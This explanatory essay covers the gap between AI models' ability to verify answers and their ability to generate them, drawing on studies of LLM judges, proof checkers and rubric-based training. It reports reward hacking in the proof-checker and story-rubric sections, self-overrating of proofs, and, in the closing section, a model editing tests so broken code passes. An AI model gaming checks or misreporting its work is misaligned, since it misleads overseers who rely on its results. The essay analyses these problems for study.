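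Without a correct reference answer, the models agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In one test, GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own answer as the reference. On questions it had got wrong, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16.

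Giving the models a reference written by an expert largely solved the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, marked answers better with such a reference than GPT-4o did without one. These models are old, and newer ones can presumably answer more of the questions, but they may have the same trouble with questions that are too hard for them.

The reference answer has to be right, though. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the existing test were either wrong or correct but based on invalid reasoning.

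A model may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers and told models to mark by the replacements. The models often failed to do so when a replacement conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring the reference is a fault in a marker whose job is to follow it, but some distrust is reasonable when 15 out of 40 references are bad.

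*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar problem in law. Models averaged less than 40% on the substance of a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's marks for the exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This fits the pattern but doesn't show that the model marked worst on the questions it couldn't answer.

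### Recognising a fact before recalling it

People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. To find out when models do this, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, so that no model could have seen them before. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact, and regularly tested whether the models could give the answer and whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

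The models learned to recognise the facts first. For a while they could judge answers well above chance but produced almost no correct ones. With more training, most of them could do both. So the gap appeared only in the middle of training, when the models had seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it.

The gap could also reopen. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and by less.

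After a fact was updated, the models were better at producing the right answer than at checking it. Once trained on the new answer, they produced it and stopped producing the old one. But when asked to check answers, they accepted both, because the training had not shown that the old answer was now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found the same three stages in commercial models by asking about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could usually both produce and recognise well-documented facts, such as recent share prices, but never fully reached that stage for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the correct score half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

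Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT-5.4 to check both scores, it will accept only Alice's about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. These checks are more useful to them than asking GPT-5.4 for the score, which it gets right only half the time.

Even so, GPT-5.4 may not be able to find the score by generating candidates and checking each one. If it checked 200 wrong scores and accepted 12% of them, it would end up with about 24 wrong scores and probably the right one, with no way to choose between them. A checker good enough to settle a dispute between two people may be useless for searching a long list.

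### Recognising a tour without finding one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a tour of a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. To check a tour, you follow it and make sure each step uses an existing line. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is NP-complete, like SAT.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on pairs of lists. Each pair contained two lists of points in a network, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. On new pairs, the model gave the Hamiltonian cycle a higher score 99.3% of the time. But when asked to produce Hamiltonian cycles itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

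This is more surprising than it may seem, because the model's scores came from the same probabilities that it used to write. To score a list *y* for a network *x*, Razin and colleagues calculated

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model writes *y*, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability before this training, and β is a positive constant. One might expect a model of this kind to score tours well only if it had learned to write them.

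But the score depends on how much training changed the probability, not on how large the probability is. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct tour from one in a trillion to three in a trillion, while an incorrect tour stays at one in a trillion. With β = 1, the correct tour scores about 1.1 (ln 3) and the incorrect one scores 0. The model ranks them correctly, but it would have to write hundreds of billions of lists before it was likely to produce the correct tour. Razin and colleagues proved that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if training increased its chance of producing a correct answer by no more than a fixed factor.

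The model only had to pick the better of two lists, and an ordinary program can check tours without error. Still, the experiment is a clear case of a model that can recognise a success but not produce one.

The finance questions gave the opposite result, probably because they required a different kind of checking. Checking a tour requires only the network and the list. But to check an answer about accounting rules, a model has to know the rules or work out the answer, unless somebody supplies a reference.

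### Turning a checker into a solver

A checker can help a model learn to produce successful answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike in plain generate and test, each round of testing also improves the next round of answers.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training program then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. After training on many questions, the model may be able to answer correctly on the first attempt.

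If all eight answers are wrong, each scores 0 after the subtraction, and the model learns nothing from the question. The model that never produced a Hamiltonian cycle would have had this problem even with a perfect checker. It would have needed easier networks to start with, or a checker that gave credit for partly correct tours.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a general rule about this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

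1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely reflects the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, not just to pass or fail them.

Wei accepts that some things are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics test or test cases for a program.

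His main evidence is that AI systems have now solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But as he says, a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about tasks that are hard to check, and the "law" is better seen as a rule of thumb.

The law covers only solvable tasks, and factoring large numbers shows why that limit matters. Factoring meets the first four conditions, but a number that is nearly a factor scores no better than any other wrong guess, so the scores can't guide training towards the answer. If "solvable" means solvable in a reasonable time, nobody knows whether factoring qualifies, so it is unclear whether the law applies to it.

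### Training a checker for proofs

For many problems, a model can be trained just by comparing its final answers with an answer key. This doesn't work for proofs, which may have no final answer, and it misses bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language.

Human experts scored each sample proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The checker had to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', so it received 0.5 if it gave a complete proof a score of 0.5.

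This left a loophole, because a checker that gave a bad proof the right score got the full reward even if the faults it listed were imaginary. Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to test whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, then used it to train the first one further. The average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the second checker also measured this quality, so the first may partly have learned to write reports that the second rated highly.

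Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, using the first checker's scores as the reward. When the model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker could easily find faults. So they made the self-assessment worth 24% of the reward and the proof 76%. A model that wrote a worthless proof got nothing if it claimed full marks, but could get 0.24 if it accurately described what was wrong. It got the full reward of 1 only if it wrote a complete proof and recognised it as complete.

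As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the checker needed new examples to learn from. At first, people marked these examples with the checker's help. Later, the checker examined each proof many times, and the second checker confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. If the second checker confirmed no faults, the proof counted as correct. This process completely replaced human markers in the last two rounds of training.

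Shao and colleagues say that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' marks. But if the checker always misses some kind of fault, repeating the check will not reveal it, and training on the results will teach the models that proofs with that fault are correct.

The best evidence that the method worked comes from outside the training process. Human experts marked the finished model's proofs and found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For these results, the model wrote at least 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and kept revising the best. So an imperfect checker helped produce a very good solver, though the hardest olympiad problems were still difficult for it.

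### When there is no right answer

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) began by testing whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could pick out its own better short stories, a task with no answer key. Qwen3-4B wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rated the chosen stories better than Qwen3-4B's single attempts more than half the time, and having more stories to choose from helped.

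Motwani and colleagues call this a generation–verification gap. But a model has a gap by their definition if it chooses even slightly better than chance. A brilliant writer with mediocre judgement would also have this gap, so their result doesn't show that the model judges stories better than it writes them.

Even a modest ability to judge answers can be useful in training, if the model being trained doesn't learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Motwani and colleagues scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the scores kept rising after the stories had stopped improving. Training on a single criterion, such as plot, kept improving the stories on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

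To solve this, the researchers added one new criterion every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

Even after training, the model won only 27.9% of comparisons with Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family, up from 1.8% before. People had to choose the criteria, and even expert readers agree only moderately about the quality of stories. The result can also depend on whether a judge compares stories directly or scores them separately. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons, but gave them an average score of 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

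Models can also improve at mathematics without an answer key. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer each question in turn, with the later ones seeing the earlier answers. They used the last answer as a stand-in for the correct one when training the models. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, and the gap between judging and producing answers shrank by 26% to 40%. The gains levelled off after repeated rounds. This makes sense if the models were learning from that gap, because they have less to learn as their answers catch up with their judgement.

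### When a model wins by cheating

A model may also exploit a weak check during testing. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. How capable the model seems can depend heavily on whether researchers count this as a success.

How researchers score cheating can change whether a model appears to succeed more often than it fails. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completing 45 honestly, cheating on 20 and failing 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if the researchers leave those 20 tasks out.

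Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it hasn't done. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the tasks out avoids both problems, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the ones the model cheated on.
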